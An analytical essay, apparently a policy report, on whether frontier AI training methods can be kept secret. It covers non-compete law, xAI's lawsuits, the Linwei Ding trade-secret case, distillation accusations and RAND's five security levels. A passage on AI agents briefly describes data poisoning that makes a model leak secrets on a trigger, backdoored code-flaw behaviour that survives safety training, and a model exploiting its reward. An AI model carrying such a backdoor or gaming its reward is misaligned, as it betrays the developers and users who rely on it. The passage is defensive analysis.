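An employer can try to delay a move with a non-compete clause, which bars a departing employee from working for a competitor for a set time. California has refused to enforce nearly all such clauses since 1872, and since 2024 its law has explicitly covered those signed in other states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so their researchers can usually resign and join a rival soon afterwards, though they must still keep the old employer's secrets.

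British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's legitimate interests. Employers can also put people on garden leave, paying them through a long notice period while keeping them away from work. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had non-compete terms of six months for some of its British staff and up to a year for some senior researchers.

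ByteDance's team improved on DeepSeek's published method within about two months, so a researcher who returned to work after a year would find many of the settings they remembered out of date, though their general skill would last much longer. Strict terms may also put off recruits. Nolan reports that DeepMind accounted for 49% of hires in research and advanced engineering across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23 but only 18.6% in 2025–26. However, the arrival of well-funded competitors is a simpler explanation for most of that drop.

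Economists have used changes in state law to estimate how much non-competes restrict movement. In 1985 Michigan began to allow them, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old statute as part of an antitrust reform. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming compared inventors who had patents in Michigan before the change with inventors in states that continued to reject non-competes. They counted a job change when an inventor's successive patents belonged to different companies. Mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to the other states, and by more among inventors who specialised in narrow technical fields.

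Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. In *Locked In?* (2022), Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues used employment records to estimate that the ban increased job mobility by 11% and new hires' pay by 4%.

Both studies suggest that non-competes slow the movement of skilled people, but only modestly. Neither covered AI researchers, whom rivals may tempt with far higher pay than was available in Michigan in the 1980s. However, the Michigan effect was larger for people with narrow expertise, which specialists in training frontier models have.

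*Regional disadvantage?* (2015), a later paper on Michigan by Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming, found that enforcing non-competes also made inventors more likely to leave for states that did not enforce them. The effect was strongest among inventors whose work had the most impact. A country that enforced non-competes to keep AI know-how at home might therefore lose some of its best researchers to places with looser rules.

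### xAI's lawsuits

Without non-competes, a California employer has to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law. Elon Musk's xAI tried to use both after several staff left for OpenAI.

xAI first sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had planned to join OpenAI. Its *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August, accused Li of breaking a confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, breaching California's computer-access law and committing fraud. According to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), the company alleged that Li had stolen its "entire code base". The court issued a temporary restraining order on 2 September. Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that followed the litigation, reads the order as a finding that xAI was likely to win its trade-secret claim. The order was not a verdict, and Li's lawyer had conceded that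 the court would issue some kind of order. Li denies wrongdoing, and the case was still open in June 2026. Copying files can also lead to criminal charges, as it did for the former Google engineer Linwei Ding.

xAI's case against OpenAI, which it filed that September, went much worse. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes Lin's finding that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and instead points to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time.

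The revised complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training, fields Li understood, and wanted secrets related to xAI's Grok 4 model. Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June. As Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports, Lin considered it routine to ask candidates about their previous work and saw no basis to infer that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. A different rule could have made employers liable for asking ordinary interview questions. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

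Both rulings were about whether xAI's allegations, if true, would amount to a legal claim against OpenAI, so the court did not examine evidence on whether any of xAI's methods had reached OpenAI. The two suits suggest that a company can quickly get a court order against a person accused of taking files, but will struggle to hold a rival responsible just for hiring its staff and talking to them about their work.

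### Whether a method moved with the researcher

If Meta built a reasoning model that resembled o1 after hiring Bansal, that would not prove that Bansal had brought the method from OpenAI. DeepSeek had published a recipe for such a model five months before Bansal moved, and Meta's engineers could have started from that and worked out the missing settings themselves or learned them from another recruit. Companies also often hire a specialist because they have already decided to work on that person's subject, in which case the project would have gone ahead anyway.

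A method does not always follow a researcher quickly to a new employer. John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper and a leader of OpenAI's post-training work, left for Anthropic in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1. Yet in nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic took up o1-style training about a year after OpenAI did. Schulman may have known little about o1 or kept OpenAI's secrets, and he stayed at Anthropic for only about six months. Anthropic may also have had other priorities.

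Larger samples show that ideas tend to move with people. In *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal studied inventors who changed companies. They counted how often the new employer cited each recruit's earlier patents before and after the move, and compared this with its citations of similar patents by other inventors. After the move, the employer's use of the recruit's earlier inventions rose by about 219% on average. Almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own earlier ideas, and their role shrank surprisingly slowly over time. Much of the knowledge apparently stayed with the recruits and did not spread quickly through the company.

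Patents are public, so this study measured the use of ideas that the new employer could already have read about. Secret training methods leave no citations. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* asks how a company could prove that a particular stolen file or method had influenced a rival's model. An investigator would need the rival's dated code, experiment logs and internal messages to show that it began testing or using the technique only after the recruit arrived. Companies rarely give outsiders such records voluntarily, and the court dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI before it had to consider this question of proof.

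## Court records and official accusations of theft

A jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing trade secrets, whereas xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI did not go to trial. Most other claims about stolen AI know-how have not been tried either, and rest on press reports or on statements by companies and governments.

### What Ding took from Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 to help develop its AI data centres. From May 2022 to April 2023 he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, the government counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern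 District of California, gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages. The smaller figure may cover only pages containing the trade secrets in the charges.

The files described the AI chips Google designs for itself, called Tensor Processing Units, and its systems built from graphics processors, which most other developers use. They also covered a custom network card, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer.

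Someone with all the files would know a lot about building and running a Google data centre, but would not have a training recipe, such as how Google chose its training text or designed its rewards. The software for coordinating chips comes closest to a training method. A large training run divides its calculations among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so better coordination gets more training out of the same hardware. RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight excludes the chips but could include this software.

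The chip designs would also have been hard to use. Helen Toner (2026) pointed out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that stolen designs are of limited use to anyone without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Toner leads CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late that year he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help China reach computing capabilities "on par with the international level". In December 2023, less than two weeks before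 he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

Ding's lawyers said that he had copied the notes to remember his own work. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes one of them telling the jury that Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did". According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anybody. Copying the files with the intent to profit from them was enough for a theft conviction. The best-documented theft of AI know-how therefore does not show that the know-how spread.

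### The verdict and the partial acquittal

On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. The charges covered seven categories of secrets, with one count of trade-secret theft and one of economic espionage for each. Toner calls Ding the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law that created both offences.

To prove economic espionage, prosecutors also had to show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government or an organisation it controlled. Each count carries a maximum penalty of 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, compared with 10 years and $250,000 for theft.

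Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions on 29 June. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes his finding of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan. Chhabria took longer to decide on the espionage counts, mainly because Ding had finished uploading the files by April 2023, while most of the evidence that he wanted to work with the Chinese state came from the following autumn. That evidence included the talent-programme application and plans to help two state-controlled organisations with a supercomputer and custom chips.

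At a hearing in June, prosecutors tried to close this gap by arguing that the download in December 2023 was part of the same continuing crime as the uploads. Chhabria replied that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft. Prosecutors also argued that Ding could have been planning to work with state-controlled organisations as early as May 2022. Chhabria found it very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October.

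On 20 August Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it. The judge thought that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, reports that Chhabria called it a rare case in which a jury had convicted without sufficient evidence of one element of the crime.

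The ruling turned on what Ding intended while he was copying, so it says little about whether the Chinese government wanted Google's designs.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

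Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants to reverse the acquittals, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). A win could restore the jury's espionage verdict without a new trial. Ding is challenging his conviction, as MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Sanctions on Ding's company and its investors

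On 19 October, before the appeals were decided, the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, as IANS reported in *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). Two were Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm that had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. The others were two MiraclePlus funds and a partnership that one of the funds owns. Americans may no longer invest in the five or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

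The department said Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of American trade secrets since January 2023. That accusation does not depend on a link to the Chinese government, so the sanctions do not contradict Chhabria's ruling. The sanctions also add little evidence that the secrets spread. Ding founded and ran Zhisuan, so the company arguably had access to the files on his computer, but nobody has shown that its engineers used them.

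China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" the next day and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It said China's AI achievements came from long-term research, investment and open cooperation, and had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

### The intrusion at OpenAI

The known case that came closest to exposing training methods never reached a court. In July 2024 *The New York Times* reported that an intruder had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but they did not tell the public or the FBI, because no customer data had been taken and they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

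In her testimony, Toner classifies what the intruder took as algorithmic secrets, her term for insights that a company keeps private. She was on OpenAI's board that year, but she cites the newspaper for this incident, not her own knowledge. She notes that a thief could get such secrets from a company's documents or messages.

The public does not know which methods the employees had discussed. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without describing its training, so a detailed conversation about that model could have helped a competitor a great deal, while a thread about an experiment that failed at larger scale might have been almost useless. There is also no public evidence that another developer received the material. The case shows that an outsider could obtain descriptions of a frontier developer's methods, but not that the theft helped anyone train a model.

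In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training datasets to leading American AI developers. Toner thinks much of it could probably be used to train advanced models. Someone who studied the stolen datasets might also work out which skills Mercor's customers were trying to improve in their models, though not how they used the data in training.

According to *AI and spies* (2026), a news timeline, *The New York Times* reported in October 2026 that US intelligence officials believed a Chinese executive linked to Megaspeed had been passing information to Beijing as part of a plot that targeted Nvidia's chief executive. China's foreign ministry called the allegations baseless. Megaspeed is a data-centre company suspected of steering Nvidia chips to China. The case is about chips and influence, and nobody has shown that it involved the theft of training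 methods.

### Accusations of distillation

The broadest accusations by American companies and officials concern distillation. In early 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each described attempts by Chinese companies to collect answers from their models. In the most detailed account, a February post, Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and reported totals of about 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges, which Toner repeats.

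Those totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A developer that divides the work this way can make each account look like an ordinary customer's. The combined total could still matter a great deal, since DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one stage of R1's training, a twentieth of the number of exchanges Anthropic reported.

The 16 million figure counts exchanges that Anthropic judged to be attempts at distillation. The company could see what each account asked and what Claude answered, but not what happened to the answers afterwards. The accused developers' training records would show how many of the answers they trained on, if any.

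The US government has since made similar accusations. The White House has accused China of distilling models on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with the three American companies, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. In September 2026, law enforcement and intelligence officials said in a statement that Chinese companies had used distillation to copy American AI laboratories' intellectual property, as Rozen and Vicens (2026) reported in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*. The statement would strongly support Anthropic's account if the agencies had their own evidence, such as messages between the accused companies' engineers, but it adds much less if they relied on the American companies' logs.

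DeepSeek's researchers responded to an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, saying that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs. Their statement does not cover the models DeepSeek has trained since. In its October response to the sanctions in the Ding case, the Chinese commerce ministry rejected the general idea that China's AI industry depends on theft, but it did not address the specific claims about Claude.

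Even if the accusations are accurate, it is unclear whether the collecting counts as theft. The American companies say it broke their terms of service, which is a breach of contract. Toner adds that using a competitor's model to recreate the competitor's training data might amount to acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

### What distillation transfers

Suppose a developer wants its model to repair software better. It could send thousands of faulty programs to a rival's model, test the repairs, and train its own model on the ones that work. It could also use the rival's model to grade its own model's repairs, then use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Either way, the developer gets training material that would otherwise have been slow or expensive to produce. Toner says this can let a company speed up or skip some stages of development.

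The developer gets neither the rival's weights nor its training method, and still needs its own base model, training system and chips. When the rival releases a better model, the developer has to collect new answers to catch up again.

DeepSeek's experiments with training smaller models on R1's solutions suggest that, in the short run, a developer trying to catch up may prefer training on a stronger model's answers to copying its training method. Keeping training methods more secret would not prevent this kind of copying, because the answers come from a product that companies sell to the public.

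Toner told the senators that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers stay close behind American ones. She considered several other factors, some legitimate and some not, at least as important. She described Chinese AI scientists as innovative and warned against basing policy on the assumption that their progress comes only from theft.

This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, since Toner acknowledged that public information does not show how much distillation helps. It fits the history of R1, whose method came mostly from published research. Toner also urged the FBI and intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese companies coordinate their distillation and whether the Chinese government helps them. Her request suggests that public evidence had not settled either question by April 2026.

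### Bias in the record

A theft enters the public record only if someone notices it and someone reveals it. OpenAI's executives knew about the intrusion into their staff forum for more than a year before the public did.

The thefts that come to light are probably not typical, because the easiest ways to steal a compact method are among the least likely to produce a court case. Ding copied more than a thousand documents from his employer's network while living in California, where the FBI could arrest him. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A more careful employee who memorised a short method would leave no files for investigators to find. A foreign intelligence officer who broke in from abroad would be unlikely to stand trial in the United States.

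For the same reason, it is almost impossible to estimate the number of thefts from the number of convictions. If investigators uncover half of all thefts like Ding's, one conviction suggests about one undetected theft, but if they uncover one in fifty, it suggests about 49. The public record does not show which rate is closer to the truth.

The record also comes mostly from American companies, prosecutors and journalists, so it mainly covers cases with American victims and Chinese suspects. Official warnings about AI theft seldom mention suits between American companies, such as xAI's against OpenAI. If an American company or agency stole a method from a Chinese developer, the developer might not notice or might not want to admit it.

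The accusers also have something to gain. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with the developers they accuse, and benefit if customers see those developers' models as copies. Evidence of copying also helps companies and officials who want tighter controls on technology exports to China. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country. Chinese companies and officials have an equally clear interest in denying the accusations.

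An accuser with a stake in the outcome can still be right. Google and the Justice Department both wanted a conviction, and the theft verdicts survived Chhabria's review even though he doubted the prosecution's motives. The distillation claims have had no comparable test. An independent auditor could compare Anthropic's logs with the training data of the three developers it named, but only if all four companies agreed to open their records.

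## Expert assessments of what secrecy would require

Court cases are a poor guide to how most methods would leak, because the easiest thefts leave the least evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND instead asked security specialists how a thief could obtain an AI company's methods and what it would take to prevent the theft. Their report, published in July 2026, builds on an earlier RAND study of how to protect model weights.

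### How RAND collected its ratings

Twenty experts took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, in their own time. Two weeks before the workshop, participants filled in worksheets. For each route of attack, they judged whether attackers at five levels of ability could use it and whether particular defences would work. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, and later asked participants and people from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, to comment on a draft.

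The experts gave yes-or-no answers. The team added these up, converted the totals to a five-point scale, and compared the scores for attackers' abilities with those for defences. Where the scores differed widely, it tightened or loosened the proposed defences.

This procedure measures how many experts agreed, not how easy they thought an attack would be. If all 20 believed that amateurs could barely manage a certain attack, it would score as high as one that all 20 thought trivial. The appendix that the study cites for the full scores does not contain them, so outsiders cannot see where the experts disagreed.

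Four of the experts specialised in security engineering, four led security teams and three knew how spies recruit and manipulate people. Only one was an AI researcher. The panel was therefore better qualified to judge how thieves work than how much the defences would harm research.

### The routes a thief could take

The study lists 44 routes of attack in nine categories. Some are ordinary computer crime, such as running malicious code, stealing passwords, and breaking or bypassing access controls. Others involve AI tools, spying on networks and rooms, physical break-ins, or a company's suppliers. The remaining category is bribing, threatening, seducing or tricking people.

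Thirty-eight of the routes also appear in the earlier study of weights. The six new ones are former employees, conversations designed to draw out secrets, surveillance from outside a building, hidden devices inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and tampering with training data so that a model later reveals secrets. For the first five, a thief needs only what someone remembers, says or has on screen.

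These routes are practical because a useful method can be short. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, rates a company's secrecy by whether an attacker can get one kilobyte, about a paragraph, of the ten most valuable kilobytes of text from the past month. It assumes that a frontier model's weights take up about two terabytes, or two billion times as much.

The experts consistently considered people the greatest weakness. They worried about spies, but also about employees who reveal a detail at a conference or a party without realising it is secret, which encryption cannot prevent.

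They also judged that even amateurs could use several routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, deception, former employees and tampered open-source software. These work because someone at the company makes a mistake, so the attacker needs little skill. Harjas (2026) recounts in a LessWrong post, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, that the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee accounts. Looking at screens can be just as effective. In a 2016 experiment cited in the RAND study, testers at 46 companies obtained sensitive information this way in 91% of attempts, about half of them in under 15 minutes.

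Valuable ideas are no harder to steal than trivial ones, as the example of the transformer suggests. A company trying to save money by guarding only its most important ideas would therefore have to recognise them first, and then keep them out of every conversation and notebook where people discuss routine work.

### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

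| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main changes in daily work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Monitoring software on laptops; no test models on the open internet | Minimal |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices; formal exit procedures; teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Low |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | No personal devices or USB drives; code names for projects; software that flags unusual behaviour; spot checks | Noticeable friction |
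| 4 | A state-backed team of 100 with a year and up to $10 million | Isolated networks; no Wi-Fi; searches on leaving; approval for foreign travel; review of papers and posts | A different way of working |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by a leading state, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Work only at guarded sites; government-style vetting; travel bans; possibly housing on site | Security comes before output |

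The study describes these costs but does not estimate the money or research time involved. It describes the first two levels as basic good practice that many developers may already follow. The third resembles what defence contractors do and is the first to include serious defences against a company's own staff.

Level 4 may be the relevant level for a frontier developer worried about foreign governments. The RAND team estimates that the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 operations of this size a year, so a leading AI company could easily be among the targets. Even for level 5, the team says only that a company could "plausibly" claim to stop most of the largest operations.

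Some of the measures could directly interfere with research. At level 4, for instance, a company plants slightly altered copies of its training recipes so it can trace a leaked copy to the person who received it. An employee who trained a model from an altered copy could waste a lot of compute unless someone kept track of which version was genuine.

### Who needs to know a training recipe

The main defence at the higher levels is compartmentalization, dividing secrets into compartments and giving each person access only to those they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain it with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of compute. To decide which data to prepare next, Dr. Chen on the data team needs to know how the savings depend on the mix of data, but not the techniques or settings in the recipe.

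With no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 1, the company encrypts and logs its chat, but any employee can still open the training team's files. At level 2, Chen asks her manager, who contacts the head of the training team, and she receives a summary of how the savings vary with the data.

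At level 3 the two teams have code names, and the summary passes through a monitored channel, which raises an alert because the teams have never exchanged anything before. At level 4 two people must approve the transfer, Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that identifies it as hers, and each team's files have separate encryption keys. Someone who controlled all of the data team's servers would learn the summary's contents but not the recipe.

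At level 5, Chen does not even know who works on the recipe. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it to her site on a storage device.

The same approach could work for a recipe like DeepSeek's for R1. The people who collected programming problems would need the answer format and the tests, but not the clipping value. The engineers who moved models in and out of the chips' memory would not need to know how the company designed its rewards. But anyone diagnosing an unstable training run might need almost all of the recipe, including the record of failed experiments.

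Splitting up knowledge can also hide problems. DeepSeek's model, for example, learned to exploit the reward for pleasing answers, and staff might have taken much longer to notice if one person had known only the reward and another only the training schedule.

OpenAI has tried something similar, called "information tenting". Only people with clearance for o1 could discuss it with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which summarizes a *Financial Times* report. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes a person familiar with the rules: "You either had everything or nothing." Some staff found the system almost impossible to work with, and OpenAI later refined it. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that tenting slowed collaboration. These accounts are anecdotal, but they suggest that even moderate compartmentalization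 noticeably hinders work.

Outsiders still do not know the full training method for o1, so OpenAI's secrecy measures may have worked. But OpenAI itself announced that the method was successful.

### Where companies would need a government

A company can buy locks and isolated computers, but it cannot grant security clearances and has little power to investigate its employees' foreign contacts. At level 5, it may also have to build facilities to the standard that US intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive material, which can require official approval. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some of these preparations to take years. Dean reports that most security professionals in anonymous polls also thought companies would need government help to reach the top level.

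Foreign travel is a risk because researchers take what they know with them. Border officers can inspect their laptops, and a foreign intelligence service can approach them at a conference. At level 4, researchers need permission for foreign trips and may work remotely only from approved, fixed locations. At level 5, they may not discuss a protected method outside approved areas, even in a private conversation.

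The rules would also limit who could do the research. At level 5, a company might give access only to people with clearance from one country's government. A developer with staff in Britain and the United States would struggle to keep one team working on such a method, and many foreign researchers could not join it. Having to live on site would probably deter many others.

Some companies have started hiring the necessary experts. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. Former officials know how spies operate, but they no longer have the legal powers of their old agencies.

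Those agencies may not be ready to help either. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

Clearances and guarded buildings also do little to stop methods from spreading through ordinary job moves. The RAND study recommends confidentiality agreements, screening and warnings for employees who leave, but in California those employees could still join a competitor soon afterwards.

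### Aschenbrenner's case for state-grade secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this kind of protection in Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work, within a few years. On that view, training methods would soon be among America's most important defence secrets.

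Aschenbrenner argued that because efficiency was tripling each year and leading companies had stopped publishing their best methods, a few years of secret progress could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. Export controls on chips, by comparison, had perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese developers. He thought it made little sense to impose those controls at great expense while giving away methods worth at least as much.

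Aschenbrenner also thought methods needed strict protection years before weights did. A thief who copied GPT-4 would soon have an outdated model, but the methods for training its successors were already taking shape, particularly in reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Thousands of people had access to important secrets, although probably only dozens needed to know how to implement any one breakthrough, and a company could vet and monitor them. Trading firms manage to protect strategies that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour.

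Aschenbrenner wrote that better corporate security would be enough for now, but that defending against a determined effort by China would require isolated data centres, secure rooms for all researchers, constant monitoring and help from the National Security Agency.

The RAND findings support much of this. The experts also thought that important methods could leak in conversation, and that companies would probably need state help against the strongest attackers. But staff across a company have to apply many methods, so "dozens" may be the right estimate of how many people know the full details of one method, while hundreds may know enough to help a rival.

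A secret may leak even if only dozens of people know it. Nevo, who later co-wrote the RAND study, gives a calculation in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Suppose 50 employees can copy a model's weights, and the company is 98% sure that each one won't leak them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The same calculation applies to people who know a method. Dean assumes a lower rate of betrayal, 0.5%, based loosely on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. The chance of at least one spy is then about 22% among 50 people, 63% among 200, and close to certainty among 2,000. Smaller groups clearly help, though both rates are guesses.

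The comparison with trading firms also has a weakness. Many of them are in New York and Chicago, where courts can enforce non-compete clauses, but most leading American AI developers are in California, where such clauses are generally void.

Aschenbrenner also predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. The breakthroughs Aschenbrenner had in mind included reinforcement learning for reasoning, and DeepSeek published a working recipe for it in the R1 paper in January 2025. But most of R1's method came from published research, so perfect secrecy at OpenAI would probably not have prevented it. Outsiders can only partly check the forecast, because other secrets may have leaked unnoticed.

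The RAND team takes no position on Aschenbrenner's conclusion. It does not estimate which insights merit protection or how much damage a particular theft would do, so a reader could accept all five levels and still think level 2 is enough for nearly every method.

### The cost to research speed

One objection to secrecy is that it slows down the company that practises it. Situational Awareness argues that America would do better to keep a lead while progressing at 90% of its normal speed than to progress at full speed and have everything stolen at once. But this argument assumes that secrecy would slow progress by only 10%, and that the choice is between no leaks and total leakage.

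How much secrecy widens a leader's advantage depends on how long it delays rivals and how much it slows the leader's own research. To estimate this roughly, suppose better methods triple the leader's efficiency each year and rivals obtain each method after two months. The leader's methods are then 3^(2/12), or about 1.2, times as efficient as its rivals'. If secrecy lengthens the delay to six months and slows the leader's research by 10%, the advantage rises to 3^(0.9 × 6/12), or about 1.6. With the same six-month delay, it would still be about 1.3 if secrecy halved the speed of the leader's research.

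That favours Aschenbrenner only if rivals do nothing except copy. If a rival's own research tripled its efficiency each year while the leader progressed at half that speed, the rival would erase a 1.2-fold lead in about four months. Independent discovery also limits how long secrecy can delay rivals. If Cottier's six-month guess for the GPT-3 era still applies, a company that kept its methods perfectly secret for two years would get little benefit from the last 18 months.

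Competition between American companies makes voluntary secrecy harder. After a year, a company that accepted a 10% slowdown to tighten security would be about 10% less efficient than a rival that did not. Aschenbrenner calls this situation a tragedy of the commons, in which every company might be better off if all tightened security but none wants to go first.

RAND's experts disagreed about whether strong security was worth the expense, though both sides generally agreed that the threat was real and that protection would be expensive. Participants with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered shielded, soundproof rooms essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were worth the money. A company could get better evidence by comparing how quickly similar projects progress inside and outside a compartment, but nobody has published such a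 comparison.

### AI agents and internal tools

Fewer people may need to know a method as AI agents write more of the code and do more of the research. Dean forecast in April 2025 that about 2,000 employees at the leading American company would have access to recent secrets through 2026, and that this number would fall to 200 and then about 100 during 2027 as research became automated. Dean thought there would probably be a spy even among the 200. The forecast assumes very rapid automation, but the mechanism is plausible because an engineer who no longer writes the training code may not need to see it.

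The agents, however, need access to what people used to know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a whole codebase may suggest code from a project its user has no permission to see. Dr. Chen might get the recipe just by asking the company's assistant why one mix of data trains better than another. To prevent this, the company would have to limit each agent to the files its current user may read, which would make the agent less useful for research across teams.

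Attackers could exploit the same tools. In 2025 researchers showed that a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant could let an outsider extract code from private projects. An attacker might also tamper with training data so that a model behaves normally until a certain phrase or date prompts it to copy secrets somewhere less secure. Security staff at frontier developers told the RAND team they worry about this. Anthropic's researchers have shown that a related hidden behaviour, inserting flaws into code when the year changes, can survive standard safety training.

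AI agents may also turn tacit knowledge into text. A rival has to persuade or hire an engineer who remembers which settings failed, but an agent's logs may record every failed run and why it was abandoned. A thief who copied those logs would get much of what an experienced team knows. Companies could delete the logs sooner, but they would then repeat old mistakes.

The distinction between protecting weights and protecting methods also becomes less clear. Situational Awareness warns that a country that stole the weights of an automated AI researcher could, with enough chips, use it to develop new methods of its own. A model trained on a company's internal research may also reveal some of it to users, so RAND recommends that, from level 2 upwards, companies review any use of secret methods as training data.

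Level 4 bars developers who work with sensitive methods from using coding assistants that send data to another company. A frontier developer can run its own model on an isolated network instead. A smaller company that rents its coding agents from a competitor would have to find an open-weight model good enough to replace them, or go back to writing much of the code by hand.

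## Historical attempts to restrict scientific knowledge

Companies can adopt most of RAND's security measures themselves, because the measures apply to their own staff and buildings. Governments have sometimes also tried to control what outsiders know and publish. The US government tried this with nuclear weapons and cryptography, and its advisers asked two scientific journals to withhold details of bird flu experiments. US export controls still cover some kinds of knowledge.

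### Nuclear weapons
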